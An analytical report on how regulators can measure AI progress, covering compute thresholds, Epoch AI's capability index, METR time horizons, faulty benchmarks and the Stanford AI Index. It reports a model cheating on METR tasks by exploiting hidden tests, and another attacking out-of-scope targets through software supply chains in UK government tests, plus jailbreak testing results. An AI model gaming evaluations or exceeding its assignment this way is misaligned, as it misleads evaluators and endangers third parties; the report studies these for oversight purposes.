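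Epoch AI concludes in its report that a rule with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It also calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and the two claims are compatible. But raising the threshold would leave more models such as R1 below it, so an official worried about both covering too many models and missing ones like R1 would need the additional indicators that Article 51(3) allows.

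One alternative, a relative threshold, would keep the count from growing rapidly. If past trends continue, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would be trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 235 above California's fixed threshold by then. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and the last public estimate dates from the summer of 2025.

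## Capability scores from Epoch AI and METR

Anyone who wants to test the compute premise needs a measure of what a model can do, and so will the Commission if it adds other indicators to the compute threshold. Most people use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, estimates time horizons for leading models. Both measures are also the usual evidence on the pace premise, because both come with an estimate of how fast the best models are improving.

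### From benchmark results to a single score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly all of its problems and later models pass nearly all of them, and at either extreme it cannot distinguish models of similar ability. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks. Results from models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

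The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies a similar idea to AI, with models in the place of students. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has an ability, which is its ECI. Epoch AI connects them with this formula:

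expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises with ability. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both of which have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
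|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In practice the calculation runs the other way, from scores to ability. Rearranging the formula gives:

ability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

If a model scores 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, the logarithm of 0.72 ÷ 0.28 is 0.94, and dividing by 0.21 gives 4.5, which implies an ability of about 150. If the same model scores 39 per cent on WeirdML, that score implies an ability of about 140. When both benchmarks are equally noisy, the best combined estimate is about 148.5, well above the midpoint, because a benchmark with a steep slope gives a more precise estimate of ability and so counts for more.

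Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, and publishes each model's score with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The raw scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them.

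Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without data on a model's compute, developer or date. The index can therefore serve as a fair test of the compute premise, provided the compute figures it is compared with did not themselves come from benchmark scores.

In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at 167, the highest on the index. The best score had risen 17 points in the 13 months since GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a model five points behind the leader is about four months behind, which helps a regulator decide how close to the leader a low-compute model must score to count against the compute premise.

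Published scores change whenever a benchmark or model is added, because all the scores are estimated jointly. The one documented shift is small. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress. Epoch AI also reserves the right to revisit its two reference models, so a regulation that used a score of 150 would have to name the edition.

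*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. Nobody has shown that one ECI point is the same amount of extra capability at 130 and at 160, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any temperature. The equal spacing comes from the logistic formula. This has little effect on the ranking of models, so the compute indicator still holds. It matters more for claims that progress is steady or speeding up, because a different formula could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another.

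### Measuring ability in human hours

METR measures AI capability in human working time instead of arbitrary points. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each one as passed or failed. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They have about five years' experience on average but no prior knowledge of the specific project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

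The model then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Its original version is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. Success becomes less likely each time the task doubles in length, and *b* sets how much less. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

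On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, so task length has to be halved about 3.4 times to raise the model's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. The log-odds of success at 80 per cent are ln(4), or 1.39, and dividing by 3.4 gives a *b* of about 0.41. With this value, the curve predicts the model's chance of success at other task lengths.

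| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |

Extending the curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, a figure too far outside the data to be meaningful. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks. Even the horizons at the two reliability levels it does publish differ widely. A minister could accurately be told either that the model handles five hours of skilled work or that it handles under half an hour.

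The average also doesn't show how much a model's success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's best-known finding is that the time horizon of AI models has grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends on the start date. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

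| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. Below it, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, although no model had changed. With the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the line between them steeper. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11 per cent, to 320 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and that the new suite is better overall. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates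 for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Revisions of this size affect the horizons more than their growth rate. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), treating the human times as uncertain. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

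A law that took effect when a model passed, say, a ten-hour horizon would therefore rest on the weaker half of METR's work. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models would get horizons that are too low, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, identifies a different weakness. It estimates from data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4, with a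 horizon under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Some of the growth in those years was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart, and a regulator relying on the chart would have overestimated progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

### Faults in the tests, and which way they point

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It added the warning in May 2026, along with results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to place the curve precisely, so a cautious reader can conclude only that the model's horizon is at least a certain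 length. This would probably make progress look smaller than it is, because two models with very different abilities could have the same lower bound.

The time horizon that METR (2026) reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR tested the model before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its standard set-up. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task the model put an exploit in its draft answers to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

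| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the result by the equivalent of a year and a half of progress. Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures probably understates its horizon, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overstates it. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

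The model's cheating is more informative about the testing premise than its time horizon. Pre-release testers look for dangerous tendencies as well as abilities, and this test revealed one such tendency, a readiness to break the rules of the task. The time horizon does not reflect that finding, whichever scoring rule is used. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, so readers depend partly on OpenAI for the account of its own model's behaviour.

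Errors in benchmark problems can also make scores misleading. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so a regulator relying on the score will underestimate the model's capability. Comparing a score on the old version with a later one on the corrected version will overstate the model's improvement, because part of the gain comes from the corrections.

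OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. A developer that had seen a benchmark's problems could train its models on them or on similar ones, making the models look stronger than they are. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the suspicion makes a high FrontierMath score weaker evidence of capability for an OpenAI model than for a model from a developer with no such tie. Epoch AI both runs the benchmark and publishes the index.

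SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that was long the standard test of coding ability, had faults that could lower or raise scores. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, which found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so an honest and perfect programmer might struggle to score much above 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score could reflect memory more than skill.

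A model's score can depend on the software around it, even when nothing is wrong with the problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that a model has to work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the benchmark's neutral set-up and 99.9 per cent with a special adapter that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026).

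Officials would overestimate Astra if they used the 99.9 to compare it with a competitor's model, and underestimate it if they used the 62.7 to judge what it can do in the hands of people who know how to equip it. For dangerous capabilities, the second question is usually the better one. METR's results changed less when it moved its tests to new software in January. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o fell from 9 minutes to 6.

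### Does a combined index cancel the errors?

People who use the ECI can reasonably reply to this list of faults that an error in any one of the index's 41 benchmarks should barely change the score. The formulas Epoch AI publishes allow a rough check of this.

A model might have 20 scores of 63 per cent, each on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and with typical noise. If a better set-up lifts one of those scores to 99.9 per cent, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the model's estimated ability rises by about 1.4 points. That equals five weeks of progress at the current rate, so the defence holds in this case. But a model needs only four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify for the index. With four such scores and the one inflated result, the same change adds about 5.6 points, or nearly five months of progress. The effect is that large because the method uses the odds of success,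 which are far higher at 99.9 per cent than at 63 per cent.

So the protection is strongest for older models with many informative scores. The newest models, which are the ones a regulator cares about, probably have fewer because they already pass most of the older benchmarks. Anyone citing a new model's ECI should also cite the range around it and the number of benchmarks it is based on.

Most of the benchmarks share a fault that averaging does not correct. Nearly all of them consist of problems that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works especially well on such problems. Real work often cannot be marked this way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR relied on Anthropic's own version of the ECI in a study of the company, it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement.

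Ramez Naam, a technology writer, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to the four months that recent estimates of the horizon suggest. This agreement is good evidence that neither calculation contains a gross mistake, but poor evidence that both measures capture real ability, because both rely on automatically marked tasks. If those tasks misrepresent ability, both measures would be wrong.

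### What METR added in November

METR has started to move beyond tasks that a program can mark. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and cheaply, and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to rate (METR, 2026).

On 20 November METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind. METR asked models to design new tests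 for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit the suspicion that automatically marked tests overstate progress in general ability. They do not refute the trend on tasks that can be marked. The update only partly addresses the ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian pointed out in October that nothing guarantees difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same steady rate beyond the existing tasks. If it does not, a 100-hour horizon will mean something different from what the old line suggests.

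### Models the public scores leave out

Both the ECI and the time horizon mostly describe models that the public can use. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. This excludes unreliable estimates, but also the models that are hardest to measure. In August 2026, its page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

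Unreleased models are a bigger gap. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their conclusions appeared in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation included models that finished training between July and October and that nobody outside the company could use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), argues that including these models makes the difference. With public models alone, a reader could still see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

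If he is right, the public index understates progress when progress matters most for the pace premise. There are reasons for caution, however. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

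Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. A reader who trusts METR's judgement should still take the finding seriously, but it does not meet the standard of external verifiability that California's law sets for its own definitions.

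OpenAI's internal figures are less dramatic. Its own version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's 14, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report also covers research tasks that OpenAI's staff assigned to its agents. Between March and the autumn, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents handled 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching over a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which jobs they hand over as the models improved.

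Naam uses data like these to argue that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons derived from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

Part of that gap is a difference in units, because METR's times come from people new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even then, a gap of three or four times would remain, and the benchmarks would still overstate progress in useful research work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Slower growth is a more serious challenge than a fixed gap, but the evidence for it is weak so far because it covers only a few months at one company, on a changing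 mix of jobs.

### General ability and danger

A model that is unreliable at ordinary research could still be dangerous, because an attacker does not need it to work four times out of five. Someone trying to break into a computer system can easily tell when an attempt succeeds, and may lose little when one fails. If each attempt is independent and has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. For that kind of misuse, the 50 per cent horizon, or one set at an even lower success rate, is a better measure of the risk than the 80 per cent horizon.

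Nguyen and Fithian's data weaken this argument somewhat. If a model's repeated runs at the same task were independent, all the runs in a set should have had the same result about 60 per cent of the time. The actual share was 83 per cent. Models tend to either succeed or fail consistently at a given task, so trying again helps less than it would if the runs were independent.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. The specialised biology models that fall below the compute thresholds would probably also rank near the bottom of the index, if they had enough scores to be included. METR's tasks are more relevant to dangerous capabilities because some involve cybersecurity, but none cover biological or chemical weapons. Neither measure is meant to show whether a developer's safeguards work, so neither is evidence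 for or against the safeguard premise.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, directly measures their dangerous cyber abilities. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it found that the newest models did better on its cyber tasks than expected from the earlier trend. It also put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. At least in this field, then, general scores gave a regulator the right direction of progress but may have understated its speed.

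A general capability score can miss large differences in how models behave, as a later test showed. In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software supply chain, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. Both models were among the three highest on the ECI that month, so an official with only the index would have had little reason to treat them differently.

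The nearly fivefold difference could reflect a difference in ability to carry out such an attack, in inclination to try, or in both. This matters for the law because a better capability score could have warned of the change if Astra was simply more able, but no capability score would have done so if it was more inclined to exceed its instructions. In that case, an evaluator would have to watch how the model behaves when nobody has told it to attack anything.

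## The Stanford AI Index

The Stanford AI Index is a yearly report of over 400 pages that covers what developers disclose about safety and what goes wrong after a model's release, neither of which capability scores cover. It also covers investment, education, law and public opinion. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) hosts it, and the idea came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project. The first edition dates from 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The ninth came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). Anyone can download the data behind the charts.

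### Who produces it and where the numbers come from

Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair the AI Index's steering committee of 18. Most members are academics, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists five with company posts, at Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) listed 11 members, two of them with company posts.

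The sponsors also include companies that the Index covers. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside summary, names the supporting partners as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, the data company Quid, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Epoch AI's main funder.

The Index team collects only a small part of the data itself.

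| Chapter | Example | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 102 notable models in 2025 | Other datasets, chiefly Epoch AI's; GitHub and other companies |
| Technical performance | Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Public leaderboards; developers' own announcements |
| Responsible AI | 362 AI incidents in 2025 | Other datasets; the Index team's table of reported safety tests; a McKinsey survey |
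| Economy | 88% of organisations use AI | Companies and consultancies, including McKinsey, Quid, LinkedIn and Lightcast |
| Science | Models' scores on chemistry tests | Published research, in collaboration with Schmidt Sciences |
| Medicine | 5% of over 500 clinical AI studies used real clinical data | Published research |
| Education | Half of US middle and high schools have an AI policy | Outside surveys |
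| Policy and governance | AI bills and national strategies | The Index team's counts, with outside policy trackers |
| Public opinion | 73% of experts expect AI to improve how people do their jobs | Outside polls |

Readers can check a figure from Epoch AI or a public leaderboard against its source, but they usually can't check one from a consultancy's survey. Developers' own test scores need the most caution. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of the Index, explains that the Index team assumes these scores are accurate, but it also describes independent tests in which models did worse than their developers had claimed.

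### Which safety tests developers report

The Index team built one of its most quoted indicators from developers' published results. For Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter, the team recorded which developers of seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had reported results on each of nine public tests of safety and related qualities. The tests cover bias, knowledge useful for weapons, hacking, resistance to misuse and manipulation, among other things.

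That makes 63 possible results, of which developers had reported five. Anthropic had reported three, and OpenAI and Mistral one each. In the matching table of nine capability tests, developers had reported 36 of 63 results.

The large gap is in what developers disclose. They also run private evaluations and pay people to attack their models, but Stanford HAI acknowledges that they rarely publish this work in a form that allows comparison. The tests that the chapter dates all come from 2024 or earlier, so a developer that had moved on to a harder test would have a blank in the table. The table could look the same whether every company tested thoroughly in private or none did. It is therefore almost worthless as evidence for or against the testing premise, that tests before release reveal dangerous capabilities and tendencies. It does show that outsiders can seldom check that premise by comparing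 models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate Stanford project whose results the AI Index reproduces, measures disclosure more broadly. It scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they built a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored low. Without these three, the average would be about 46, so roughly two-thirds of the fall remains, though the new indicators may explain some of that. IBM's high score raises the average, and the median developer scored 35.

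| Developer and model | Total score, 2025 | Share of points for disclosing compute |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 11% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 22% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 11% |

The last column helps explain why Epoch AI has no high-precision compute estimate for any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The two companies that disclose everything about compute are not competing to build the largest models, so their disclosures do little to help test the compute premise.

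### How the incident count works

The Index takes its incident data mainly from the AI Incident Database, a public database launched in 2020 that records cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit cases, mostly from press reports and academic work, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for each case to count. Stanford HAI prefers this database because its records are reliable, but notes that the manual process is slow and favours English-language media and highly visible cases.

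The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), the same chapter in the previous year's report, the 2024 figure was 56.4 per cent higher than the 2023 figure, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The count grew by a little over half in both 2024 and 2025. Editors keep adding older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the figure for any year may change.

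The number that reaches the chart depends on more than harm:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share that become public × share that the database records

Suppose AI systems caused 2,330 harmful events in 2024 and the same number in 2025. If the database recorded 10 per cent of them in the first year and 15.5 per cent in the second, it would show 233 incidents and then 361, almost exactly the real figures, although harm had not changed. Journalists write far more about AI than they did a few years ago, so it is plausible that a larger share of incidents now becomes public, though nobody has measured this.

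The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on the counting method. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. In January 2026 its six-month average was 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising sharply, but both depend on news coverage, so press attention could be the cause.

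The survey that the Index runs with McKinsey avoids this problem by asking companies directly. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This looks like heavier use in companies where AI had already gone wrong, rather than AI going wrong in more companies. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) similarly attributes the database's rise to wider deployment. The survey leaves out China, and managers may not hear of every incident.

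The count also gives each incident the same weight. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include fraudsters who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans, and websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. These cases caused harm, but far less than the 50 deaths or billion dollars of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the chapter does not name the models that the criminals used. The total could therefore triple without giving a regulator any information about the most capable models.

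Incidents inside laboratories are the least likely to appear in the record. If an unreleased model evades its restrictions during an internal test, there may be no outside victim to complain and no journalist who knows about it, and the developer has little reason to publicise it. Developers send California summaries of internal risk, but these are confidential, so they do not fill the gap. The absence of recorded laboratory incidents therefore does not support the market-entry premise.

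### Other evidence on the five premises

The best-known claim in the 2026 edition concerns the pace premise. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose in one year from about 60 per cent of the human baseline to nearly 100 per cent. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated these figures as plain scores. To compare different tests on one chart, the Index team divides the best model's score by the score it has set for humans. A model that scores 63 per cent where humans score 60 appears as 105.

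The same chapter also charts raw scores from a public leaderboard, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8 per cent. If the comparison with humans uses that score, the human baseline can't be much above 77 per cent. But the leaderboard gives every model the same supporting software, so the Index may have used a higher score from elsewhere. Either way, a minister who read "nearly 100 per cent" would think AI had solved the whole test, when the best model on that leaderboard failed nearly one problem in four. Faults that OpenAI's audit found in the test probably account for some of those failures.

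Two other tests support the claim of fast progress without this difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions in many subjects, the best score rose from under 10 per cent to 38.3 per cent in a year. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a real computer, it rose from about 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent, within six points of human performance. At that speed, either test could become too easy to be informative well before the AI Act's first full review in 2029. This is decent evidence against the pace premise if the rules depend on the skills these tests measure.

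The most useful figures on the compute premise come from biology. MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on the standard ProteinGym tests. GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, beat one nearly 200 times larger. At six operations per parameter per token, MSAPairformer would need about 1.5 × 10^16 training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A leading biology model can therefore be far below the legal thresholds, though success on these tests does not make a model dangerous.

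The comparison for general models is weaker. The report describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as comparable to Grok 4 on several tests, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, gives OLMo 3 a score of 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 a score of 92.7, which means OLMo 3 got three times as many answers wrong.

The evidence on safeguards comes mainly from AILuminate, a test of how models respond to requests for dangerous or illegal help in 12 categories. Under ordinary use, most models earned "good" or "very good" on its five-step scale. When testers tried to trick the models into answering, nearly every score dropped, some by a full step or more. An official who judged protections by ordinary use would have overestimated them. However, the safeguard premise concerns what happens over time, and AILuminate compared two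 conditions without following any model after release. It also identifies the models in the attack test only by number, so a regulator could not act on the results.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a better example of protections failing later. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the chatbot's filters in an update, and within hours users were sharing its antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The failure came from the developer's own change, not from users finding a new way around the protections, so any judgement made at release no longer described the product.

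### Corrections and criticism

The Index changes after publication, so early copies may have different numbers. The first version of the opening chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used Epoch AI's records from 12 February and counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. The later full report uses records from 22 April and gives 59 and 35. The total number of models rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, so much of the change probably came from assigning countries to models already on the list, or from counting some models under more than one country.

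Stanford HAI states the dates in a footnote and warns that the database keeps growing. The revision updated the country totals in the text but kept the claim that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, which the new data may not support. The chart that sorts models by how people can access them has 98 models for 2024, and for 2025 it has 95 in the first version and 102 in the second. According to another footnote, the totals in this chart may not match others in the chapter. But ten weeks of new data turned the chart's fall into a rise, so the reported fall is not evidence that the pace of AI has slowed.

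The revision also cut the estimate of the water needed each year to run GPT-4o from the drinking needs of 12 million people to those of 1.2 million, apparently to correct an error.

Stanford HAI reports that up to 42 per cent of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, citing GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If that is what it means here, reviewers confirmed faults in 21 questions of a much larger set, and the benchmark is in far better condition than the report suggests. The summary of the responsible-AI chapter also mixes up two separate tests, so that the drops in accuracy of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on one appear to be results from the other.

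Like any report that summarises hundreds of other people's results in a few sentences each, the AI Index will sometimes get one wrong, and the error then spreads under Stanford's name. Publishing the data files is the best defence, because sceptical readers can check the numbers themselves.

The Index's sponsors seem a smaller problem than the assumption that developers report their scores accurately. That assumption deserves more attention because it favours every developer, whether or not it gives money. Google and OpenAI, both sponsors, appear in the report with low transparency scores and mostly blank rows for safety tests. A sponsor could more easily influence which topics the Index covers than what a published dataset contains, and an outsider could not easily detect that influence.

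Another criticism is that the Index concentrates on the United States and China. For notable models, this mostly reflects who makes them, since the chart lists only two from Europe in 2025. But the Index measures China less well than China's prominence in it would suggest. The McKinsey survey omits China. The private investment figures, $285.9 billion in the United States against $12.4 billion in China, leave out the Chinese government's investment funds, as Stanford HAI acknowledges.

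The headline claim that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, which the Index presents as a lead of 2.7 per cent. Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them is meaningless. Under the standard formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The two models are therefore close in how much people like their answers, but this provides little information about which country's models are more dangerous.

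### What the faster trackers do not have

The Index is more useful for tracking slow changes than recent ones. It comes out once a year, so it is slower than Epoch AI or METR, and its tables of leading models are out of date within months. But its series on notable models begins in 2003, and its incident series and chart of benchmark scores both go back to 2012. Regulators need that history to judge whether a jump in the latest figures is unusual.

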